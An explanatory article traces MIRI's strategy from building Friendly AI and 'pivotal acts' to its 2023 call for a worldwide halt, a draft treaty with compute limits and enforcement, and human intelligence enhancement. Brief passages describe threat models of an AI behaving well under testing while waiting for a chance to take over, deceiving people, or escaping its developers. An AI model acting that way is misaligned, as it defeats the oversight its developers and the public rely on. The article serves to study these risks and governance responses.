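# MIRI's 2023 call to halt AI and its continued transhumanist goals

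## MIRI's aims and plans before 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people and tries to warn the public about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013. According to a history on MIRI's website, its first goal was to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. From about 2003 its staff studied how to build such an AI safely. In 2023 they began asking governments to stop everyone from building it, though they still hoped humanity would have it one day.

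Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is Yudkowsky's closest partner in the later plans. Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI and, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, wrote most of its mathematical research agenda. He had just become executive director when he held an online question session, *I am Nate Soares AMA*, in June 2015. He and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Soares thinks AI could wipe out humanity within a decade and has paid nothing into a retirement account for the past ten years, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026).

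### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. The idea is older than MIRI. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1964, in a passage that jefftk reprinted in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026). Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. MIRI's staff still expect AI to pass the human level quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, where within about a year AI went from never having beaten the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

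Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Meeting that condition is roughly what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI works well, but the goal its makers gave it fell short of what they meant. Yudkowsky (2015) noted in *AI alignment* that the field was previously called "Friendly AI". He also used that phrase for what the field was meant to produce, a superintelligence good for humanity, which is how it is used below.

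Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to surpass present human limits, such as lifespan and intelligence. MIRI developed among people who held this view. The Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that MIRI co-founded, covered AI alongside brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a discussion of MIRI's 2017 strategy, a MIRI representative said that a trustworthy AI project would have to care about both present-day welfare and "transhumanist astronomical goods", meaning the enormous amount of value that a civilisation with transhumanist technology might create.

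Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the development of a dangerous technology. Differential progress means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work, so that the protection is ready first. Let C be the date when someone becomes able to build a superintelligence, and A the date when someone knows how to align one. On MIRI's view, the outcome is good only if A comes before C. Alignment research is meant to make A come sooner. A halt (an internationally enforced stop to frontier AI development with no fixed end date) would delay C, and full relinquishment would prevent C from ever arriving. From about 2003 to 2022, nearly all of MIRI's work was meant to make A come sooner.

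### The plans from 2000 to 2022

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described how the organization's plans had changed (MIRI, 2024). He wrote that its mission had always been to get humanity safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but that it had pursued this mission in very different ways over time.

In 2000, MIRI planned to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. The change was probably more gradual than it appears in Bourgon's summary, because Yudkowsky had already written a long treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001.

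From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI worked mainly on building a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, which led to the discussion site LessWrong. MIRI thought its little-known field needed people who took risks of human extinction seriously and could reason well about unfamiliar problems.

In 2013 MIRI cut back on outreach and turned to mathematics. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues explained in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that nobody else was going to make the technical progress, and that some insights about strategy would come only from doing the research. The programme was called agent foundations. It began from the premise that standard theories of rational choice put the decision-maker outside the world it acts on. A real AI would be part of the world it reasoned about, would have to model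 itself, and might build successors whose goals it needed to trust. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that covered such an agent before anyone built one.

MIRI next changed its plans because senior staff had concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of human ability, was likelier to come soon than they had thought, as MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains. They continued the mathematical research and added a programme that relied heavily on engineering. MIRI was still very small. Its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017), set a goal of about ten new research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and put MIRI's spending for the year at roughly $1.9 million. Donors gave $2.5 million. MIRI kept most of the new work confidential, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years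 looking for a better plan, arguing with other alignment researchers and writing up its view of the situation.

Shorter accounts tend to simplify this history. In a later fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research into building such AIs without catastrophe, which omits the early attempt to speed up their development. *DoomsdAI*, a newspaper profile in DT Next, describes Yudkowsky as having spent 20 years telling anyone who will listen that building powerful AI is a terrible idea, though for much of that time he was trying to work out how to build one.

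### From a Friendly AI to a task AI

Bourgon grouped the years by what MIRI's staff worked on, but did not mention that the kind of machine they wanted someone to build also changed.

The Friendly AI of the early plans would have run the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a machine a "sovereign" because it acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. Yudkowsky proposed giving it the goal of coherent extrapolated volition, which means roughly that the AI should do what humanity would want if people were smarter, better informed and more coherent. The proposal leaves aside questions on which people would still differ after all that reflection. The plan also requires extraordinary confidence in the builders. Arbital's *AI alignment*, part of a wiki that Yudkowsky largely wrote, describes this type of AI as one that would "neither require nor accept further direction",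 so a mistake in its goal would be permanent. It ranks this type as the hardest class of Friendly AI to build.

*Task-directed AGI*, an Arbital page that Yudkowsky started in June 2015, defines a task AI as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort. The page gives several reasons why a task AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can stop and ask its users what they meant. It needs only enough power for the job at hand, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Its makers would also need to convey much less to it. Explaining "cure cancer", including unstated conditions such as not killing the patients, is hard, but it may be easier than explaining everything people value. Yudkowsky still did not think the problem was easy, and the page describes the improvement as a step down from "impossibly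 difficult" to "insanely difficult".

The drawback of a task AI is that people give it orders. They may be tempted to misuse it every time they use it, and it may be the most powerful tool on Earth. The builders of a sovereign AI face that temptation mainly while they are designing it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the safety argument in the comments on the same page. He argued that an AI that constantly had to consult humans would soon become impractical, and that one that predicted their answers would be about as safe, because most prediction errors would do no lasting harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious machine could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-run effect of AI burritos on society, and that the caution was plausibly much easier to build than the knowledge. He put the chance that a sovereign was a lot harder to build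 at more than 50%, well short of certainty, and MIRI's later plans relied on that judgment.

### The pivotal act

A limited AI is worth building only if it can do a job that justifies the risk. MIRI calls such a job a "pivotal act", meaning a single large intervention that ends the danger of someone building an unsafe superintelligence. Yudkowsky's definition, now hosted on LessWrong, is broader and covers any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, including one that only greatly improves the odds of a good outcome.

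The page's main example shows why the wider version matters. Suppose a task AI can build advanced machinery but does not model human minds in any detail. Its users tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software (whole-brain emulation, or uploading). They upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each day outside gives the researchers about 27 years of thinking time. The researchers still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but they are no longer racing the rest of the world at equal speed and have time to check their work.

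Yudkowsky wanted to keep the term narrow, since people can claim that almost any project has some remote bearing on the fate of the world. One of the page's illustrations is a deck of cards in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one, and cards are dealt until an ace appears. Raising the red share of the aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and dealing the cards 1% more slowly isn't pivotal either. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembers proposing that an AI could earn billions of dollars and hearing that the act had to be much bigger. Her colleagues had in mind something on the scale of melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

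Critics have objected to the concentrated power the idea calls for. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for reaching the same safety through many acts by many institutions, which is slower to coordinate but involves less extreme risk-taking.

In its 2017 appeal, MIRI explained how a task AI fitted its hopes by reasoning backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity should choose its long-run future carefully, and so needs a stable period in which to think. That period cannot begin until the acute risk from AI is over. Ending that risk would take some powerful new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get one in time was to have task AIs do science and engineering. Those AIs would have to be aligned and no more capable than the job required. The project building them would need a technological lead, tight security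 and a thorough understanding of its own system, and it would need to have chosen a type of AI that people can understand. MIRI directed its research at this last requirement.

So the move to task AI postponed the larger hope without abandoning it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends a task AI for a project's first AI and treats the sovereign as a possible target for its second.

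### When the aim changed, and who was to build the machine

MIRI did not announce this change, and the evidence dates it only to around 2014 to 2016. The best evidence comes from the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Wei Dai, who has criticized MIRI's plans since 2004. In that discussion, Eli Tyre recalled an intentional switch "around 2016" but was not confident of the year. Dai used an AI research tool to search the old documents, and its answer was 2014 or 2015. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which supplied the word "sovereign", came out in July 2014, and Yudkowsky's page on task AI dates from June 2015. The reasons for the change are even harder to establish. One reader of the 2017 strategy complained that MIRI had never explained why it went from one step to two.

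The participants also disagreed about whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself. Dai is sure that it did in its early years. Yudkowsky had said in a video that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us", and in 2013 MIRI's then director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" doing so. That year MIRI reworded its official mission to say it would build an AI only if necessary. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and spent many hours a week with MIRI researchers over roughly a decade, remembers a plan to make technical progress, grow a research field and improve the judgment of the people who would make the big decisions. After readers misunderstood the 2017 appeal, MIRI said that it was describing what a good outcome would probably look like and was "not trying to develop AGI". The two sides may be remembering different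 years, but in every version of the plan someone would deliberately build a powerful AI.

### What there is to explain

By 2023 MIRI had reversed its policy. It wanted governments to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until humanity understood far more. Yet in the document announcing this new strategy, MIRI also wrote that never building one would be "an enormous tragedy". If its hopes had not changed, what were the reasons for its earlier policy?

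MIRI says it reversed its position because it became less hopeful about a technical solution and found that the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. These reasons explain the change but not why MIRI held its earlier position, as an invented example shows. Suppose two groups each choose between alignment research and a halt by multiplying the chance of success by the value of success. Both give alignment a 10% chance. The first group values the two outcomes equally and gives a halt a 5% chance, so it backs alignment. The second gives a halt a 15% chance but values the future that alignment would bring twice as highly, so it also backs alignment, by 20 to 15. If both then cut their estimate for alignment to 1%, both will call for a halt and give the same reason. Yet the first group originally preferred alignment because it thought a halt was less likely to succeed, while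 the second did so because it wanted the future that alignment would bring.

The feasibility explanation is that MIRI did not seek a halt because it thought one was infeasible. The values explanation is that MIRI did not seek a halt because it wanted superintelligence and the future it could bring about. The strategic-error explanation is that MIRI's estimates of feasibility were bad, and that it could have known this from the evidence available at the time. This third explanation could be true alongside either of the others.

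## The call for a halt and the hopes that stayed

All three explanations concern a change of policy. From March 2023 on, MIRI and its staff asked for a halt that could end, rather than a permanent ban, which would have meant giving up superintelligence along with the old plan. A halt that ends once people can build a superintelligence safely is compatible with most of MIRI's older hopes. MIRI and its staff were vague at first about what would end the halt, and the treaty they drafted in 2025 would make it hard to end.

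### The TIME article

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. Yudkowsky did not sign, and on 29 March he explained why in a TIME article titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that six months would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, everyone on Earth would die.

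Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. People had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman AI safe, even in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median estimate was that AGI was only nine years away. On those figures, people would learn how to align a superintelligence roughly twenty years after they could build one, and a six-month pause would barely narrow that gap.

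Yudkowsky therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable systems with less computing power. If the United States acted first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

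Yudkowsky would have considered one exception to the halt, for AIs trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train them on text from the internet, or to the point where they start talking or planning. He would have dropped the exception at once if it complicated matters. He gave no reason for choosing biology, though it is the field that human enhancement would draw on.

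Some critics accused him of calling for violence, others of calling for nuclear strikes. He replied on Twitter over the next two days, and the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article includes his replies. He accepted that an effective treaty might mean war or sanctions that starve families, and wrote that he had been frank about this so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth these consequences. He meant that the allied countries should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this well in advance so that nobody misjudged them. He had not proposed that anyone use nuclear weapons first.

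He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance ready to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal. He called it a "last resort" and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted that humanity had this one.

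Yudkowsky's article called for a moratorium with no end date, but nothing in his argument required it to last forever. He repeatedly tied his forecast to present conditions. He wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and that they could in principle make an AI that cares about them. A reader could still take the article as a call to give up superintelligence for good, because he described no benefits it might bring and named no event that would end the moratorium.

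### MIRI's policy in 2024

By January 2024, MIRI's official policy was to seek a halt. In its strategy update that month, it set three objectives. The first was to increase the chance that major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the first. The third was research, including work on alignment, though MIRI had come to doubt that alignment research could succeed in time without a halt. MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

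The update gave two conditions for ending the halt. Humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, would have to change "drastically". People would also have to be able to keep the systems away from malicious or careless actors. The second condition goes beyond alignment, since an AI that reliably does what its operator wants is still dangerous if a thief operates it.

If governments were unwilling to halt AI development, MIRI's fallback was for them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. This is a much smaller commitment, because a government can build an off switch without first accepting that AI is likely to kill everyone.

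Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in the update. She agreed that MIRI could help with a short-term policy push, but thought its longer-term advantage lay in research. She wanted more of that research to support regulation, for example by working out safety standards and how to measure whether a system meets them. She also expected MIRI to achieve more by persuading decision-makers in the laboratories and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for major regulation within one to three years. She disagreed about how MIRI should use its staff, but did not argue against a halt. In November 2024 she and Aaron Scher published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* through MIRI, which is close to the kind of work she had asked for.

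Readers of the update disputed the more basic judgment that researchers would not solve alignment in time. One commenter argued that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hard. The commenter noted that physicists had searched for the ether for decades until Einstein found better concepts, and argued that alignment might likewise be solved within ten years. Another commenter, who defended MIRI's emphasis on the difficulty of alignment, was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve it in time. Without that premise, this commenter would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention", so on this view the case for a halt depends on how hard alignment is.

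MIRI was blunter in its *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May. It gave its objective as "Shut it Down" and said it wanted to convince the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide. It feared that ordinary political bargaining would turn a strong law into a useless compromise. It thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone, including their own children. Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. MIRI declined, partly because many other organizations were already making a milder case in public while their staff agreed with MIRI in private. In the meantime, it asked governments and laboratories to install the off switch.

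### What MIRI still hoped for

In a footnote to the words "Shut it Down" in its communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it "would be tragic" if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI, because so much potential would go to waste. It wanted people to build such systems after they had learned to do it safely. The remark about an "enormous tragedy" in the January update is also in a footnote, but MIRI wrote in the main text there that a safe transition to smarter-than-human AI would bring unprecedented prosperity. The communications strategy mentions this hope only in the footnote, so someone who reads just the main text won't learn what MIRI wants after a halt.

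For the claim about tragedy, MIRI referred readers to Soares's October 2022 essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. Soares set out a scale of outcomes from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia" and considered how good the future would probably be in different cases, including one where humans solve all the problems of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want and one where they build and deploy a superintelligence that is not aligned with that.

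A superintelligence that pursues what people would ideally want is good almost by definition, so it is not very informative to learn that the first case goes better. The claim that superintelligence is *necessary* is more important. If humanity could have an amazing future without one, it would lose little from a permanent ban, and anyone who feared extinction should probably prefer a ban to a halt. Otherwise, a permanent ban would give up much of what the future might hold. The other half of the title, "far from sufficient", explains why Soares did not conclude that people should hurry. Building a superintelligence badly would lose both the amazing future and the people alive now.

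Soares published the essay five months before Yudkowsky's article in TIME. MIRI cited the essay as its own view fifteen months after it appeared, when MIRI had already adopted the halt as policy. This is good evidence that MIRI did not come to favour a halt by losing interest in superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about why MIRI had not favoured a halt earlier, since people can keep the same hope but change how much weight they give it in their decisions.

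### From a slogan to a draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since worked out what a halt would involve. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025) compared a halt with three other courses: a United States government race to build superintelligence first, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. It rated the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under the threat of sabotage, and high under the other two courses. Barnett and Scher wrote for their team rather than for MIRI as a whole.

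The halt Barnett and Scher proposed has up to three stages. Governments first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that has escaped its developers. They then impose a pause of months or years while they set up a longer moratorium. Barnett and Scher acknowledged that a halt would be difficult to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI, and they called it "not a complete strategy". They also saw a medium risk that it would lock in a bad political order, because governments would need central control over computing. Their immediate request was still the off switch.

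During the long moratorium, people could keep using narrow AI in biology and medicine, and governments would allow more uses as understanding improved. The plan thus included a version of the exception that Yudkowsky had been ready to drop in 2023. Barnett and Scher also suggested that an international project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, might develop advanced AI slowly under the moratorium. They named human enhancement and whole-brain emulation as other routes to a good future.

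Yudkowsky and Soares's book of September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a conditional thesis, though its title sounds unconditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) quotes the book as arguing that superintelligence would cause human extinction if people built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. That argument supports a halt until both the techniques and the understanding have changed greatly, but not afterwards.

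Scher and his co-authors belong to the same governance team. The longer 2025 version of *An International Agreement* contains a draft treaty with article-by-article commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. In Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The preamble, like the book's thesis, refers to "present conditions".

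The draft treaty is more exact than the TIME article about what would stop. It limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Anyone could do a run below 10²² operations without approval or monitoring. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require both, and the treaty would prohibit anything larger. The upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Owners would also have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI models.

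A limit on computing would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, below even the threshold for monitoring. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the cap. The governance team would also prohibit research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers. Its members say they dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it.

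The agreement also still allows airstrikes, under certain conditions. Under Article XII, a member could act against any state that was trying to build superintelligence, including one that had never signed. Except in an emergency, it would first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military action. It would have to keep its response proportionate, state publicly what would end it, and stop once the threat was gone.

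The drafters expect superintelligence to follow the halt. An appendix sketches six stages by which the world might reach and use such an agreement. The fifth is "Solving for ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and the sixth is "Safe implementation of superintelligence". The drafters present this sequence as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation, but it shows that they see a halt as a way to reach superintelligence safely.

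Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made the same point to a general audience in May 2026, in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* He asked for an agreement to prevent superintelligence until people have a "radically better understanding" of the technology. He also said that building a superintelligence that people could steer would be the single greatest thing humanity could do for its future flourishing, and added, "I want that future."

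Bourgon was less sure of disaster than Yudkowsky had been in TIME. He put the chance that things go very badly at 75% or more on some days and 25% on others, and considered either figure unacceptable. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. This makes the proposal easier to defend, because someone can accept it while thinking that superintelligence would probably turn out well. But the argument also depends more on the halt being temporary. Someone who sees a 90% chance of a wonderful outcome has good reason to wait for better odds, but much less reason to give up that outcome forever.

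### What would end the halt

MIRI and its staff have described the end of the halt in several ways.

| Source | How long the halt lasts | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Indefinitely | No stated condition |
| MIRI, strategy update, January 2024 | No fixed length | Drastically better understanding, and security against malicious or careless actors |
| MIRI, communications strategy, May 2024 | No fixed length | Knowing how to build the systems safely |
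| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | "Years, decades, or centuries" | Justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe |
| Scher and colleagues, 2026 | As long as necessary, potentially decades | A proven alignment field, consensus on its methods, controls on misuse, and a monitored global project |
| Bourgon on Clearer Thinking, May 2026 | No fixed length | Radically better understanding, and progress on other problems such as who controls the AI |

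None of these is a permanent ban, but the conditions for lifting them have become more specific and more demanding since 2023. Scher and colleagues want the field of alignment to have years of success in solving problems before anyone relies on it. They add that political leaders may want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and international instability before lifting the restrictions. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but would rather prepare for a long one, since leaders could still end it early.

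The treaty as drafted makes it doubtful that leaders would do so. Article XV gives it "unlimited duration". The parties would meet every three years to review how it was working, but an amendment would need a consensus of the Executive Council. With only the United States and China on the council, either could keep the ban in force after researchers had solved alignment, out of caution or because it distrusted the other. The drafters want this rule because it stops governments from weakening the treaty under short-term pressure, but it would equally block a well-founded decision to end the halt. Withdrawing would not free a country from the ban, since it would have to give twelve months' notice, surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and remain subject to military action if it tried to build a superintelligence.

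MIRI noticed part of this problem in 2024, when it wrote that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to proceed. It mentioned Soares's preference for human enhancement or whole-brain emulation partly because success there would be easier to recognise. Bourgon also thinks a society can hold a technology back for too long. He told Clearer Thinking that the slowing of nuclear power was a tragedy because fear of real risks grew out of proportion and people lost an enormous benefit.

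The halt could also end because it failed. Scher and colleagues warn that a country might secretly build a superintelligence despite the agreement. Leaders who feared this would have to weigh that risk against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building one themselves, possibly before anyone had met the conditions for doing so safely.

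## Human enhancement as the route from a halt to superintelligence

A halt meant to last until people understand AI far better can end only if someone reaches that understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers could do it even with decades to spare, so they want to make some researchers more intelligent first. This was already Yudkowsky's reason for the biology exception in his TIME article. He told an interviewer soon afterwards that nobody would solve alignment in a few years and that he hoped human enhancement would work. MIRI wrote in a footnote to its January 2024 strategy update that both men thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. Yudkowsky had discussed enhancement back in 2008, and Wei Dai had urged MIRI to consider it even earlier.

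### The plan

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Governments would first shut down frontier AI development. Biotechnologists would then raise some people's intelligence one or two steps beyond that of scientists like Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. A large number of these people would work on alignment for years or decades, and nobody would build a superintelligence until they had solved it. They would design the superintelligence piece by piece, whereas developers today train a network without knowing how the result works inside.

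The authors care more about the enhanced researchers' judgment than their speed. They think alignment can be solved, but that a human researcher's belief that he has solved it is weak evidence that he has. They compare the field to alchemy. Alchemists should, in principle, have been able to tell that they did not know how to turn lead into gold, yet they fooled themselves for centuries. Their failures killed few people, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would kill everyone, so the researchers must know beforehand whether their method works.

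The authors cite Einstein as someone who could reach the right answer in advance. He worked out general relativity from slight evidence, decades before engineers could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. The authors hope that people a little beyond his level would catch themselves rationalising and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident.

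Nobody can test this hope yet. Einstein is a mixed example because he also spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never succeeded. The plan requires people's judgment about their own ideas to improve as their intelligence increases, beyond the levels of either that anyone has observed.

Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the human enhancement plan would work, though they have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches. They present enhancement as the most promising of several options that do not rely on AI, and want society to explore the others too. They are more confident that enhancement deserves more funding, and they offer to connect funders, researchers and policymakers.

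### Why not just take more time?

Soares explained in an October 2023 essay why he did not simply want a pause for alignment research. One of the three obstacles he saw was that research on aiming an AI also tends to make it more capable. To learn what an AI is pursuing, researchers have to find out how it works inside, and Soares expected them to find a mess of hacks and coincidences. Anyone who untangled it could aim the AI better, but could also make it faster and more reliable. He guessed that the gains in capability would come first.

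The next obstacle was that officials would have to decide which projects could go ahead. Soares thought they might manage this if several teams had shown that they understood existing AIs in detail, for instance by writing programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does. He expected a confusing mix of weaker claims instead, with one laboratory pointing to an AI that rarely uses bad words and another to tests in which its AI could not yet deceive people. Officials who didn't know what these claims lacked would find it hard to keep refusing every project.

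The last was that a theory of how an AI thinks would have to work the first time it really mattered. Soares imagined testing a would-be dictator by making him mock dictator of a small town. He might behave well because he knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so the test shows little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that behaves well in a laboratory has not yet had a real opportunity to take over.

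Soares concluded that the world should stop AI development entirely and look for a way around the problem. He recommended other routes to a transhumanist future, such as uploading, which he thought was dangerous but less dangerous than AI. As a fallback, he wanted AI to go back to being a science of how minds work.

Enhancement would help with some of these obstacles more than others. Smarter researchers would be more likely to get a theory of alignment right the first time. But their discoveries would also show people how to build more capable AIs, so the halt would have to stay in force while they worked. Officials of ordinary intelligence would still have to decide whether to accept the theory, which is harder to check than whether the researchers are geniuses.

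Yudkowsky made a related case in January 2025 in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella about ways to govern AI. He emphasised the limits of human thinking and people's poor record of getting new kinds of projects right on the first try. Some listeners agreed about these problems but thought enhancement was an excessive response. One suggested that if the main problem is overconfidence, an organisation could correct for it by changing its rules and habits, which would be much quicker than creating enhanced researchers.

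Another listener thought alignment might need only more time, people and money. The field is young and has had little funding, and on this view it is probably about as hard as other technical fields, where people of ordinary intelligence have made fast progress. The usual reply is that engineers can measure whether a change made an AI more capable, while alignment researchers often cannot tell whether they have made progress. That is a reason to expect slower progress, but it does not show that unenhanced people would fail. A halt could begin before anyone settles this question, and unenhanced researchers could keep working throughout it. If they succeeded, enhanced researchers would not be needed.

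### Why people, and why the race must stop first

AI companies have proposed using AI to do the alignment work instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in the supplement, arguing that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human scientists can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous. They also argue that people would have no reliable way to check its answer or to train it specifically for such work.

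They think enhanced humans would be safer because such people would start from ordinary human minds, with essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. The smartest people alive today share other people's basic social motives, whereas an AI trained to sound friendly has only learned the outward behaviour. The enhanced researchers would also need only enough intelligence to design a reliably good superintelligence, without becoming superintelligent themselves.

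Under this plan, the enhanced researchers would try to build a machine whose goals match people's, so that nobody has to outwit it or make it act against its goals. This answers the common objection that a person with an IQ of 200 could not control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. The researchers might still fail, but a gap in intelligence between them and the machine does not by itself make success impossible.

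The authors insist that enhancement cannot replace a halt. They write that it is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032", or whenever the next basic breakthrough in AI comes. They argue that even if current AIs helped biologists produce people much smarter than Einstein, those people probably could not solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race. A company that wants only a powerful AI would still have less to do than one that also wants it to be aligned.

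### How far the technologies have come

Embryo selection is the most modest of the genetic routes. A couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. The gain is small because all the embryos get their genes from the same two people. Suppose the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of less than 5 points. The best of a hundred would be about 7.5 points above the mean. Dai put von Neumann's level at an IQ of about 180, 80 points above the average person. Selection over several generations would add up, but one sceptic thought it would take a century or two to breed much smarter people that way.

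Gene editing could be much stronger, since it can introduce variants that neither parent carries. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's interview, an advocate whose company develops editing methods estimated that around 20,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, and that a person with every favourable one would have a predicted IQ of about 1,700. The advocate did not expect such a person to be possible, and suspected that even an IQ of 300 would require other changes to human nature. But the advocate claimed that existing data would be enough to produce people with IQs in the high 100s or low 200s.

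The advocate cited chickens as evidence that large changes are possible, since breeders have made them 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. A critic objected that intelligence might behave less like weight and more like running speed, which the body limits more strictly. Nobody has the data to settle this, because no one has tried to push human intelligence far outside its normal range.

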